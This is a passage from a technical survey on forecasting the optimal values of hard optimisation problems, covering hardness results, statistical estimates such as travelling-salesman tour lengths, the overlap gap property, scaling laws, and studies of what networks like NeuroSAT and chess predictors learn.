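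*Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (Bafna, Minzer and Vyas, 2024) avoids this by using only a small selection of the combinations, arranged in a highly connected structure called a high-dimensional expander. The translation makes the gap as wide as desired and multiplies the instance's length by only a power of log n. Combined with Håstad's work, it implies that under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, telling satisfiable formulas from those with a best score of at most 7/8 + ε takes at least 2^(n/(log n)^C) steps, where the constant C depends on ε.

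For some other problems, permitting a larger error saves time. An instance of set cover that takes about 2ⁿ steps to solve exactly can be solved within a factor of 1 + ln r in about 2^(n/r) steps. With r = 10, the exponent is ten times smaller and the solution is at most about 3.3 times the optimal size. Bafna and colleagues showed that, under the same hypothesis, no algorithm that takes 2^(n/(log n)^C) steps can guarantee a factor better than r, where C now depends on r.

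The hypothesis no longer supports these conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI announced refutations on the same day, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, November 2026) and *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, November 2026) treat the matter as settled. The new algorithms solve 3SAT with n variables in 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))) steps. That exponent grows more slowly than n, but faster than n^0.99 or any other power of n below 1.

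Brunner and colleagues propose returning to Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt's 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis, which states that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps. They derive from this hypothesis and Dinur's translation that detecting some constant gap for MAX-3SAT takes more than 2^(m^(1−ε)) steps, where m is the number of clauses. A factor of log n in the length is too small to affect this bound. Bafna and colleagues' translation also adds only such factors, so the same argument applies to the gap between 1 and 7/8 + ε.

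*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) shows that the new algorithm can also count, for every j, the assignments that satisfy exactly j clauses, which gives the exact optimum of MAX-3SAT. This takes 2^(O(m/√(log m))) steps. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, even a rough estimate better than 7/8 takes nearly as long, in the sense that the exponents differ by a factor smaller than any fixed power of m. The same paper calculates that methods of this type gain nothing for general 3SAT formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so the algorithm has no practical use so far.

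Some limits on polynomial-time estimates also relied on the refuted hypothesis. One concerns the densest k-subgraph problem, which is to choose k people from a network of n so that as many pairs of them as possible know each other. Pasin Manurangsi showed under the Exponential Time Hypothesis that no polynomial-time algorithm comes within a factor of n^(1/(log log n)^c), for some constant c. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the factor ruled out is 2^((log n)^(1−ε)), which is smaller but still exceeds any fixed power of log n. The results in the table are unaffected.

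### Predictors that the theorems do not exclude

A predictor that handles only certain kinds of instances may do much better than the table suggests. If the cities lie on a road network without bridges or tunnels and distances are measured along the roads, polynomial-time algorithms can find tours as close to the shortest as desired. Luca Trevisan proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this in spaces where the number of dimensions grows at least in proportion to log n, unless P = NP. For many random instances, simple statistics give a close estimate of the best value.

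The theorems also don't cover errors wider than the gap. Forecasting that a formula's best score is about 94% of its clauses takes no computation, and a forecast guaranteed to be within 20% may be enough for a company that only wants to know whether its delivery routes will exceed 10,000 km. But such forecasts couldn't be used for the searches described earlier, because translating the questions to create a gap works only if the predictor's errors are smaller than that gap.

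Finally, a trained predictor may be accurate because of a huge amount of computation done in advance. NP-hardness concerns a single program that works for every input length, whereas training could produce a separate predictor for each length and store the results of that computation in its weights. If the number of weights and the time per forecast are polynomial, the gap translation still applies, and a sufficiently accurate estimator would yield a polynomial-size circuit for SAT at each length. P ≠ NP would not rule out such circuits, but most experts think they are unlikely to exist, because Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that their existence would collapse a hierarchy of complexity classes above NP to its second level.

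No such argument applies without a limit on storage, since a table could list the answers, though it would be enormous. Ten variables allow 960 different clauses with three different variables each, and so 2⁹⁶⁰, or about 10²⁸⁹, formulas, even though any one of them can be solved by trying all 1,024 assignments. None of these theorems shows whether a predictor with a billion weights could handle formulas with 1,000 clauses, because that is a question about one fixed size.

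## When the best value follows from the statistics of the instance

A salesman who has to visit 1,000 addresses scattered at random over a 10 km by 10 km square can forecast the length of his shortest tour without a map. For n addresses in an area A, with straight-line distances, the length is about 0.7124√(nA). The forecast here is 0.7124 × √(1,000 × 100), or about 225 km. The true length tends to be a few percent more because addresses near the edge have neighbours on only one side, but this percentage shrinks as n grows.

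Jillian Beardwood, John Halton and John Hammersley proved in 1959 that for independent, uniformly random points, the length of the shortest tour divided by √(nA) approaches a constant. Nobody has found an exact expression for it. The value 0.7124 comes from numerical studies, and *New Bounds for the Euclidean TSP Constant* (Dong and Cao, 2026) proves that the constant lies between 0.6421 and 0.8810. For the 1,000 addresses, these bounds correspond to 203 km and 279 km.

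The length is predictable because it is the sum of many local contributions. An address is on average 158 m from its nearest neighbour and 237 m from its second nearest. Every stop on a tour has two legs, and each leg is shared by two stops, so the tour averages at least (158 + 237)/2 metres per stop, or about 198 km in total. *An Improved Lower Bound for the Traveling Salesman Constant* (2019) refines this argument. Moving a single address typically changes the shortest tour by a few hundred metres at most, and the effects of individual placements largely cancel out over 1,000 addresses.

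The formula gives a length but no tour. It uses only n and A, so it gives 225 km however the addresses are scattered, even after the salesman lengthens a road to test whether he needs it. He can still find a good tour, for example by cutting the square into narrow strips and going through them in turn, alternately from left to right and from right to left. The 1959 proof used such a tour to show that the constant is at most 0.9212, which corresponds to 291 km. For points in the plane, slower polynomial-time algorithms can find tours as close to the shortest length as desired.

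The forecast depends on how the addresses are distributed. If all 1,000 are on one straight 10 km street, the shortest tour is at most 20 km long. The forecast also depends on whether the addresses are independent. *Beardwood-Halton-Hammersley Theorem for Stationary Ergodic Sequences* (2013) gives a counterexample in which each point on its own is uniformly random, but the points depend on one another and the tour length follows no such law.

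### Estimates from a sample

Someone who doesn't know how an instance arose can measure its statistics instead. A minimum spanning tree connects all the points of a network using links with the lowest possible total weight. *Approximating the Minimum Spanning Tree Weight in Sublinear Time* (Chazelle, Rubinfeld and Trevisan, 2005) shows how to estimate that weight by looking at only a tiny part of the network.

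Suppose the network has n = 1 billion computers, and each possible link costs 1 or 2. Without the links that cost 2, the network splits into c separate pieces. The cheapest tree uses links of cost 1 inside the pieces and c − 1 links of cost 2 between them. It has n − 1 links, so it costs n + c − 2. With more than two possible costs, one counts the pieces at each cost level.

To estimate c, we pick a computer at random, explore its piece and write down 1/s, where s is the number of computers in the piece. The s computers in a piece contribute 1/s each, which adds up to 1 per piece, so the total over all computers is c. If 10,000 random computers give an average of 0.3, then c is about 300 million and the tree costs about 1.3 billion. The standard error is at most 5 million. If we stop exploring a piece after 200 computers and write down 0, the estimate falls by at most 5 million. We then look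 at no more than two million computers and their links, and the same number would be enough for a trillion computers.

For an average of d links per point, whole-number weights from 1 to w and a relative error ε, the estimate takes time proportional to dw/ε², apart from a logarithmic factor. Chazelle and colleagues also proved that no method can be much faster. Czumaj and Sohler estimate the length of the shortest travelling salesman tour in a metric space in less time than it takes to read all the distances. The shortest spanning tree helps because the shortest tour is at least as long as the tree and at most twice as long. The upper limit holds because one can walk around the tree, using every link twice, and skip the places already visited.

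The estimate doesn't include a tree, and writing one down would take a billion entries. But anyone who can read the whole network can easily find a tree by going through the links from cheapest to most expensive and keeping each one that doesn't close a loop.

For MAX-CUT, sampling can also lead to a solution. In *Property Testing and its connection to Learning and Approximation*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron studied dense networks, in which the number of links is a sizeable share of n². To estimate the size of the best cut, one can take a random sample of points, find the best division of the sample and scale up the result. The estimate is unlikely to be much too low, because the best division of the whole network also divides the sample. It is less obvious why the estimate isn't too high, since a good division of the sample might not extend to the other points. *Graph limits and parameter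 testing* (2006) calls it "quite surprising" that a large cut in most samples implies one in the whole network.

We can find the division itself by majority vote. In the best division, no point has more than half of its neighbours on its own side. Suppose we draw 20 random points and try all 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to divide them. One of these matches the best division of the network, and we can use it to put every other point on the side opposite most of its neighbours in the sample. The actual algorithm places the points in several batches and draws a new sample for each. The sample size depends on the permitted error, but not on n. Once we know the right division of the samples, we can find any given point's side with a few lookups, and place all the points in time proportional to n.

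However, the permitted error is a fixed share of n², so the estimate is worthless for networks with few links or for questions about small differences between cuts.

### Cliques in random networks

For cliques in random networks, the forecast is accurate but nobody knows an efficient way to match it. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and each pair know each other with probability 1/2. The expected number of cliques with x members is the number of groups of that size times the chance that all pairs in a group know each other:

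C(1000, x) × 2^(−x(x − 1)/2).

The average number of cliques with x members is about 17 for x = 15 and 0.03 for x = 16, so the largest clique usually has 15 members. The variance shows that the average of 17 is unlikely to come from a few networks with very many 15-member cliques while most have none.

A greedy search picks any person, keeps only those who know that person, picks one of them, and so on. Each pick halves the number of candidates, from 1,000 to 500 to 250, so the search ends with about ten people. For large n, the greedy search finds a clique of about log₂ n members, while the largest clique has about 2 log₂ n. Karp asked in 1976 for a polynomial-time algorithm that beats the greedy search by a constant factor, and Gamarnik (2025), in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*, reports no progress on this in almost fifty years.

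With 1,000 people, there are about 3 × 10¹¹ cliques, and a computer can list them all to find one with 15 members. With a million people, there are about 10⁴⁷ cliques, too many to list. The largest has about 33 members, and the greedy search finds one with about 20. *Cliques, Quasi-Cliques, and Bicliques in Random Graphs* (Le, Pavan and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds larger cliques by running longer. For any η between 0 and 1, it finds a clique of (1 + η) log₂ n members among n people in about n^((η²/2) log₂ n) steps, which is still more than polynomial.

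A simple combination of methods explains the exponent. We search greedily until about n^η candidates are left, then list all the cliques among them. In the network of a million people, ten greedy picks leave about 1,000 candidates. The largest clique among these candidates has 15 members, which together with the ten picks form a clique of 25.

P ≠ NP is a claim about the worst case, so it doesn't explain why this is hard in random networks. Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, calls the problem embarrassing, both because the best known method is so naive and because no theory accounts for its limit. He also describes a problem with a much wider gap between the best value and what known efficient methods find. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from a standard normal distribution and want to divide them into two groups whose sums are as equal as possible. There are 2¹⁰⁰ divisions and the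 differences are typically around 10, so the smallest is about 10/2¹⁰⁰, or 8 × 10⁻³⁰. For n numbers, the best known efficient method leaves a difference larger than the smallest by a factor that grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ.

### The overlap gap property

Comparing good solutions with one another gives a partial explanation. Among 1,000 people, there are on average about 115 pairs of 15-member cliques with no members in common and about 8 pairs with 14 in common, but only 0.06 pairs with seven in common. In larger networks, intermediate overlaps disappear for cliques close enough to the largest size. A problem has the overlap gap property if any two solutions above a certain quality are either very similar or very different.

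This property prevents stable algorithms, whose output changes only a little when the input does, from reliably finding very large cliques. Suppose a stable algorithm always finds one. We run it on a random network, then redraw the links one at a time until every link is new, running the algorithm again after each change. The first and last networks are independent, so their cliques have almost nobody in common. The clique changes by only a few people at each step, so at some point it must share an intermediate number of people with the first one. The overlap gap rules this out if it also holds between solutions for different networks in the sequence, so the algorithm must sometimes find only smaller cliques.

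The theorems that Gamarnik reviews concern the reverse problem, finding large groups in which nobody knows anybody else, in networks where people know a fixed average number of others. Comparing two solutions at a time shows that local algorithms, which decide about each person only from that person's surroundings, can't exceed about 85% of the optimum. Comparing many solutions at once shows that no stable algorithm can exceed half the optimum, which simple algorithms already achieve. *Optimal Hardness of Online Algorithms for Large Independent Sets* (2025) also proves hardness for algorithms that decide about one person after another, as the greedy search does.

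An efficient but unstable algorithm may still exist. Finding the shortest path between two points is easy, but *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) shows that this problem can have an overlap gap in random networks. Closing one road can change the whole route, so no stable algorithm finds it. *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* (2025) adds that the gap disappears when the problem is formulated differently. An overlap gap is therefore evidence about certain methods, and weaker evidence about the difficulty of the problem itself.

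### A theory of the value that guides the search

In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, which comes from the physics of disordered magnets, every pair among n people has a random score, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The task is to divide the people into two groups to maximize the total score of pairs in the same group minus the total score of separated pairs. Giorgio Parisi found a formula for the best total around 1980, and Michel Talagrand proved it in 2006. The best total is about 0.763n^(3/2), or 24,000 for 1,000 people. A random division usually gives a total between −1,400 and 1,400, and a standard method from linear algebra gives about 20,000.

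*Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Montanari, 2018) presents an algorithm that, with high probability, gets within any chosen percentage of the optimum in time proportional to n². The algorithm starts with everyone at 0, halfway between the groups at −1 and +1, and moves them in many small steps until they reach one end or the other. Each step is at right angles to the earlier ones and improves the total as much as possible. An equation from Parisi's theory determines how far each person moves, based on the stage of the search and the person's current state. The equation doesn't contain the scores, so one solution works for every instance.

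Montanari's proof assumed that the similarity, or overlap, between two good divisions drawn at random can take any value in an interval starting at zero, without gaps. With a gap, the small steps could not reach the optimum. *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (Lopatto, 2026), a preprint written with the help of language models, proves that there is no gap at any temperature below the critical one. This is what Montanari's theorem needs, so if the proof is correct, the guarantee no longer depends on a conjecture. *FRSB in the SK spin glass* (2026) builds on this result to show that the interval also has no gaps at zero temperature.

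If the scores belong to groups of four people instead of pairs, stable algorithms fall short of the optimum by a fixed fraction. A variant of Parisi's formula gives the best value they can reach, so the theory predicts both the optimum and what a limited optimizer can achieve.

### Why the clique formula does not find the clique

Suppose someone uses the clique formula as the predictor in a search-to-decision reduction on a random network of 1,000 people. After she picks the first person, about 500 of that person's acquaintances remain. The formula gives 13 for the largest clique among 500 people, so she expects a clique of 14. She gets the same forecast whomever she picks, so it doesn't help her choose. Counting common acquaintances doesn't help in large networks either. Le and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every group of k people in a random network of n people has almost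 exactly (n − k)/2ᵏ common acquaintances, for every k up to nearly log₂ n.

Some choices are better than others, though. If the first person belongs to a clique of 15, their acquaintances contain a clique of 14, one more than the formula gives. On average at most about 250 of the 1,000 people belong to such a clique, and they are the ones for whom the forecast is wrong. To pick one of them on purpose, she would have to use information about the links. The acquaintances of someone picked that way are not a typical random network, so the formula doesn't apply to them.

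The sampling estimates use the links, but replacing one link changes the spanning tree's weight by at most one part in 1.3 billion, far less than the estimates' error. In MAX-CUT, by contrast, the division of the sample determines which side of the cut every other point goes on, so the difference between a good and a bad division is large enough to measure.

Montanari's algorithm works because the theory still describes the instance after each step. Every step reuses the same scores, which would normally make the later positions depend on those scores in complicated ways. The algorithm subtracts a correction at each step to cancel this effect, so for large n the positions have the distribution the theory predicts, and the theory's equation remains a reliable guide to the next step. A formula for typical instances can guide a search that stays within the conditions under which the formula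 holds, but nobody has found such a search for large cliques.

### Scaling laws

Developers of language models also forecast the result of a limited optimizer from a few statistics. The optimizer is gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, for the loss that a larger run will reach. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used the form

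L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other five numbers come from the fit. With their numbers, a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens should reach a loss of about 1.94.

Developers can forecast a model's loss before training it, and use the forecast to choose between a larger model and a longer training run. They still have to train the model to find its weights. They can't work out the weights one at a time by asking what loss to expect if the first weight is 0.3, because the forecasting formula doesn't take individual weights as input.

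Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, which helps make it predictable, like the length of a tour with a thousand legs. Scores on individual tasks are much harder to predict. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), some improve steadily with scale, others level off, and some get worse. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

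Scoring rules cause some of this irregularity. Suppose an answer counts as right only if all ten of its tokens are right, and the errors are independent. A model that gets 80% of the tokens right then scores 11%, and one that gets 95% right scores 60%. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that better metrics reduce the irregularity but do not remove it.

The same paper describes a more dependable relation between loss and ability. Models that are pretrained on the same data and reach the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. One can then forecast a model's loss and infer its task score from it, but the inference can fail if the pretraining data change.

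A more detailed measurement also improves the forecast. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* presents a neural network that predicts task scores from the losses on individual tokens instead of their average, and gives a range for each prediction. Across 66 tasks, the network beat logistic scaling laws by 44% on average. Unlike a formula in N and D, it requires token losses from a trained or partly trained model.

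## What networks learn when trained to predict outcomes

A neural network trained only on outcomes could learn statistics like the ones that predict tour lengths, or it could learn to build a solution internally and report whether it succeeded. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) presented NeuroSAT as a first test of this for SAT, and NeuroSAT learned to build solutions. In training, it received one bit for each formula, indicating whether the formula was satisfiable, and was given no assignments. Yet when it answers "yes", one can almost always read a satisfying assignment from its activations, the numbers it computes while producing its answer.

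### One bit per formula

The training formulas come in pairs, one unsatisfiable and one satisfiable. A program adds random clauses to a formula until it becomes unsatisfiable, then negates one literal in the last clause to make it satisfiable again. Any literal in that clause will do, because every assignment that satisfied the earlier clauses makes all the literals in the last one false. For example, the formula "(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not x or not y)" becomes unsatisfiable if (x or not y) is added, but not if (x or y) is added instead. With 40 variables, a formula has almost 200 clauses, and the two members of a pair differ in one literal out of about a thousand.

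NeuroSAT is a graph neural network, which works on points joined by links. It has one point for each literal and one for each clause, and each point holds a list of 128 numbers. In each round, every clause updates its list using messages from its literals, and then every literal updates its list using messages from its clauses and its negation. All literals share one set of learned rules and all clauses share another, so the same trained network can handle formulas of any size. After 26 rounds, the network turns each literal's list into a number, called its vote, and the average vote is the forecast.

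Selsam and his co-authors trained the network on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables. It was right on 85% of new formulas with 40 variables (96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones). An ordinary sequence network that read the clauses as lists did no better than chance, even on its training formulas.

In the first rounds, almost every literal votes weakly for "unsatisfiable". If the formula is satisfiable and the network classifies it correctly, the votes suddenly switch to a confident "satisfiable" and then stop changing. Otherwise the votes for "unsatisfiable" continue but never become confident, however long the network runs.

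At the switch, the lists for the 80 literals separate into two clusters, one for the literals that are true in a satisfying assignment and one for those that are false. A standard clustering algorithm finds the two centres, and each variable x gets its value according to which centres the lists for x and "not x" are closer to. Nobody knows in advance which cluster holds the true literals, so one tries both. This method found a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas.

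The forecast was therefore no more accurate than the search. Ignoring the votes and answering "yes" only after finding a satisfying assignment would give the right answer for every unsatisfiable formula and 70% of the satisfiable ones. Half of the test formulas are satisfiable, so this method would be right 85% of the time, the same as the network's forecast.

The network could also solve larger problems than it was trained on. It solved fewer than 10% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables in 26 rounds, but 25% in four times as many rounds. Selsam and colleagues also gave it formulas that encode colourings, cliques and similar problems on graphs with ten points. It solved 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable ones in 512 rounds, although they had over two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable formulas. It is hard to see how statistics of the training formulas could produce these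 assignments.

### Other training data, other procedures

Without the pairs, the network might have learned just to count variables and clauses. Large random formulas with three literals per clause are almost always satisfiable below about 4.27 clauses per variable, and almost never above it. A network trained on formulas with 3 and with 5 clauses per variable could therefore do very well by counting. Counting doesn't help with NeuroSAT's training data, because both formulas in a pair have the same number of variables and clauses.

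But training on pairs that differ by one literal doesn't by itself make a network search for a satisfying assignment. In a second experiment, Selsam and his co-authors trained the same architecture on pairs in which the unsatisfiable formula always contained one of three small contradictions, each made of three to nine clauses. The satisfiable formula contained the same clauses with one literal negated. The resulting network, NeuroUNSAT, classified every test formula correctly. It searched for the contradiction instead of an assignment, and when it found one, it predicted "unsatisfiable" with high confidence. In 98% of cases, the literals involved in the contradiction formed their own cluster. As far as the researchers could tell, the network had simply memorised the three patterns.

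NeuroSAT and NeuroUNSAT were both trained with one bit of supervision per formula, and both had to detect a single changed literal. But only NeuroUNSAT's formulas contained a small, recurring pattern that indicated the answer.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained the architecture to predict, for every literal, whether any satisfying assignment makes it true. A search that had to make all its queries at once would use these. The network was highly accurate and made reasonable predictions after only a few rounds. Unlike NeuroSAT, it made both false positives and false negatives, and its predictions didn't switch suddenly. So a network can learn to answer the queries that guide a search without any visible sign that it found a solution first.

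*G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023) compared several architectures on seven kinds of formulas. On medium-sized formulas, NeuroSAT was right more than 99% of the time when the formulas encoded dominating-set or vertex-cover problems, but only 78% of the time on pairs that differ in one literal. Accuracy alone doesn't show which networks search, since a network could reach 99% with or without searching. From further experiments, Li, Guo and Si concluded that such networks learn something like greedy local search and have trouble learning to backtrack. That would explain why NeuroSAT never assigns high confidence to a "no", because local search can find a solution but cannot prove that none exists.

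### How NeuroSAT finds an assignment

Two studies from 2024 examined what NeuroSAT computes from round to round. Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Learning in the Wild*, found that two directions in the space of 128 numbers account for about 98% of the variation between the literals' lists. A literal's position along the first direction shows whether it is currently true or false. Its distance from zero reflects the variable's support, which is the number of clauses that only this variable satisfies. Take the four-clause formula again:

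(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃)

In its solution (x₁ false, x₂ true, x₃ true), only x₂ satisfies the first clause, only x₁ satisfies the third, and only x₃ satisfies the fourth. Each variable therefore has a support of one, meaning that changing any one of them would violate one clause.

After the first round, the network's assignment is always the majority vote, in which a variable is true if it appears at least as often without a "not" as with one. For the formula above, this is already the solution. From about round 30 on, the network changes fewer than two variables per round on average, all of them with little support. This resembles WalkSAT, a local search from the 1990s that repeatedly picks a violated clause and changes one of its variables.

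Shoham and colleagues wrote these steps out as a textbook algorithm, which they describe as a guide to what the network does rather than an exact copy. They also make no claim about how the network chooses which variables to change between the first round and the thirtieth, when it changes tens of them per round and gets closer to a solution. When the network fails, its lists record support less accurately. The inaccuracy could cause the failure, or it could result from being far from a solution.

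They also used the idea of support to improve WalkSAT, which found solutions about 1.5 times faster as a result. They trained a simpler network, with 91% fewer weights, to reproduce NeuroSAT's lists. It solved as many formulas as NeuroSAT, but they could not successfully train it on the one-bit task directly. So some networks that can carry out the search may still not learn it from outcomes.

In *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024) compared the network to semidefinite programming, which represents the points of a MAX-CUT problem as arrows. They treated the literals' lists as arrows and computed the score that a semidefinite program would maximize for formulas with two literals per clause. This score rose from round to round. They also removed the votes and classified formulas by how cleanly the lists formed two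 clusters. These classifications were right 85% of the time, as often as those made with the votes.

If the network carries out a search, the usual ways to improve a search should help it. Hůla and his co-authors started the network from 16 sets of random lists, then fixed the variables with the clearest values and ran it again on the formulas that remained. This raised the share of satisfiable 40-variable formulas it solved from 80% to 94% without further training.

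*Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a network loses by seeing only outcomes. It compares the same designs trained in three ways: on the single bit for whether a formula is satisfiable, on satisfying assignments, and without labels, by rewarding the network for satisfying clauses. The table gives the share of satisfiable 40-variable formulas for which each network produced a satisfying assignment. LSTM and RNN are two kinds of update rule.

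| Design | One bit | Assignments | No labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points per variable, LSTM | 59.2% | 56.8% | 62.0% |
| One point per variable, LSTM | 52.2% | 66.4% | 56.4% |
| One point per variable, RNN | 56.6% | 68.8% | 51.6% |

The first design, which is closest to NeuroSAT, did about as well when trained on the single bit as on the full assignment. The other two did 12 to 14 percentage points worse with the single bit. A fourth design, with two points per variable and an RNN, did not learn from the single bit at all.

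Unlike the original NeuroSAT, these networks were somewhat better at forecasting whether a formula is satisfiable than at finding a satisfying assignment. Their forecasts were right 80% to 84% of the time, while answering "yes" only when the clusters gave a working assignment was right 76% to 80% of the time. The votes may reflect other signs of satisfiability, or the clustering may miss some assignments that the network has found.

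NeuroSAT is a weak solver. *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver*, by Ozolins, Freivalds and colleagues (2021), presented QuerySAT, a network that proposes trial assignments and gets feedback on how well each one satisfies every clause. On random formulas with up to 200 variables, it solved 97% in 512 rounds, against 47% for a network derived from NeuroSAT. But hand-written algorithms do better than both. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, by Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), compared methods on random formulas with up to 256 variables. It counted how many formulas each method solved, out of those that at least one method could solve.

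| Method | Three literals per clause | Four literals per clause |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT, trained without labels | 84.5% | 47.5% |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% |
| Focused Metropolis Search | 99.98% | 95.2% |

Focused Metropolis Search is a local search similar to WalkSAT. Versions of NeuroSAT trained with labels did much worse than the one in the table. For large formulas with three literals per clause, Skenderi and colleagues estimate that NeuroSAT stops finding solutions at about 3.8 clauses per variable and Focused Metropolis Search at about 4.2, close to the limit of 4.27.

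In these tests, the number of rounds was twice the number of variables. If the number of rounds stayed fixed as formulas grew, each literal's list would depend only on nearby parts of the formula, so the overlap gap property's limits on stable algorithms would apply.

### Forecasts for tours and integer programs

Marcelo Prates and colleagues applied the same idea to the travelling salesman problem in *Learning to Solve NP-Complete Problems* (2019). Their network takes a map and a target length and predicts whether a tour shorter than the target exists. Each map appears twice in training, once with a target 2% above the length of the shortest tour and once with a target 2% below it, so the map alone gives no information about the answer. The network was right about 80% of the time with these targets, and more often with targets further from the shortest length. Varying the target until the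 network's answer changes gives an estimate of the shortest length to within about 2%. That is usually too rough for the salesman's method of lengthening one road at a time, because on a map with dozens of cities many detours add much less than 2% to the tour.

In *Learning Optimal Objective Values for MILP* (2024), Lara Scavuzzo, Karen Aardal and Neil Yorke-Smith trained a graph network to help an existing solver by predicting the optimal value of integer programs. A solver often finds the best solution long before it can prove that nothing better exists, and a good forecast of the optimal value indicates when this has happened. The forecaster also uses data from the solver's search so far.

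Other forecasts are about the solver. No SAT solver is the fastest on all formulas, so predicting which one will do best on a given formula is useful. SATzilla, an older system, does this with hand-made statistics, some of them taken from graphs that link variables in the same clause. *GraphBench* (2025) includes a test of how well graph networks can choose a solver or predict its performance. These forecasts don't need to include a satisfying assignment, since the chosen solver will search for one.

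A standard graph network cannot predict some outcomes, however long it trains. Ziang Chen and colleagues proved this for integer programs in *On Representing Mixed-Integer Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks* (2022). For example, the network must make the same prediction for two problems, only one of which has a solution. Both have six variables that must each be 0 or 1, and every two neighbours must add up to 1. In the first problem, the variables form a single ring, and alternating 0 and 1 around it satisfies all six conditions. In the second, they form two separate rings of three, and no solution exists because values cannot alternate around a ring of three.

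In both programs, every variable appears in two conditions and every condition contains two variables. If all variables start with the same list of numbers, they all receive the same messages in each round, so their lists remain identical within and across the two programs. The network therefore has to give the same forecast for the feasible program and the infeasible one.

This affects NeuroSAT too, because it starts every literal with the same list. If each condition is written as two clauses, (x or y) and (not x or not y), NeuroSAT gives the same answer for the satisfiable formula and the unsatisfiable one. Chen and colleagues also proved that graph networks can represent feasibility and optimal values as accurately as desired if each variable receives a random number at the start. The random starting lists that Hůla and colleagues used distinguish otherwise identical variables in the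 same way. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them or that the network would be small.

### Chess from win probabilities

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to forecast the results of chess moves and then let it play. Their paper, *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, used 10 million games from the website Lichess. For each legal move in each position, the chess program Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the probability of winning after that move, which produced about 15 billion examples. The network, a transformer with 270 million weights, learned to predict which of 128 intervals the estimate would fall into.

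To play, a program uses the network to forecast the result of every legal move and picks the move with the highest expected win probability, without looking ahead at replies. A visitor with forecasts of an agent's results can match the agent in the same way, but here the forecasts contain errors. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, but only about 2300 against other programs. Stockfish, with 50 milliseconds per move, was stronger than the network.

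Ruoss and his co-authors also trained networks to imitate Stockfish by predicting its best move. Choosing the move with the best predicted outcome worked better in their main comparison. But the outcome-predicting network got about 30 times as many training examples from the same games, because each position has about 30 legal moves and only one best move. This may explain some of its advantage.

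The network's input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. In a completely won position, it may give several moves a win probability of almost 100%. Each of them preserves the win, but the forecasts don't show which makes progress, so the program can move back and forth without ever giving checkmate. The researchers worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all had forecasts above 99%.

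These results don't show whether the network computes future moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for this in a different network, the one that proposes moves for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They chose puzzles in which the best line is clear but hard for a weaker network to find. A simple classifier could use the network's activations to predict the player's next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. To test whether the network uses this information, they replaced activations with ones from a slightly altered position. Replacing those at the square where the later move would end had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move.

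Diogo Cruz extended this work in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025). He found signs that the same network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although this varies greatly between positions. Both studies examine how the network chooses moves, so they are only indirect evidence about networks trained solely to predict who will win.

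### Language models forecasting their own success

A language model can learn to forecast whether it will solve a task before it tries. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model answer each question many times, then trained it to predict, from the question alone, how likely its answers were to be right. The forecasts were good on questions like those in the training set. On new kinds of tasks, they were still somewhat informative, but the probabilities were less accurate.

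A model may already contain such a forecast without being trained to make it. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Iván Vicente Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues recorded a model's activations after it had read a question but before it wrote anything. A linear classifier trained on trivia questions predicted from these activations whether the answer would be right. The classifier also worked on other sets of factual questions, and did better than asking the model how confident it was. It did much worse on questions that required mathematical reasoning. This may be because a model can recognise a familiar subject at once, but its success at a calculation depends on steps it has not yet taken.

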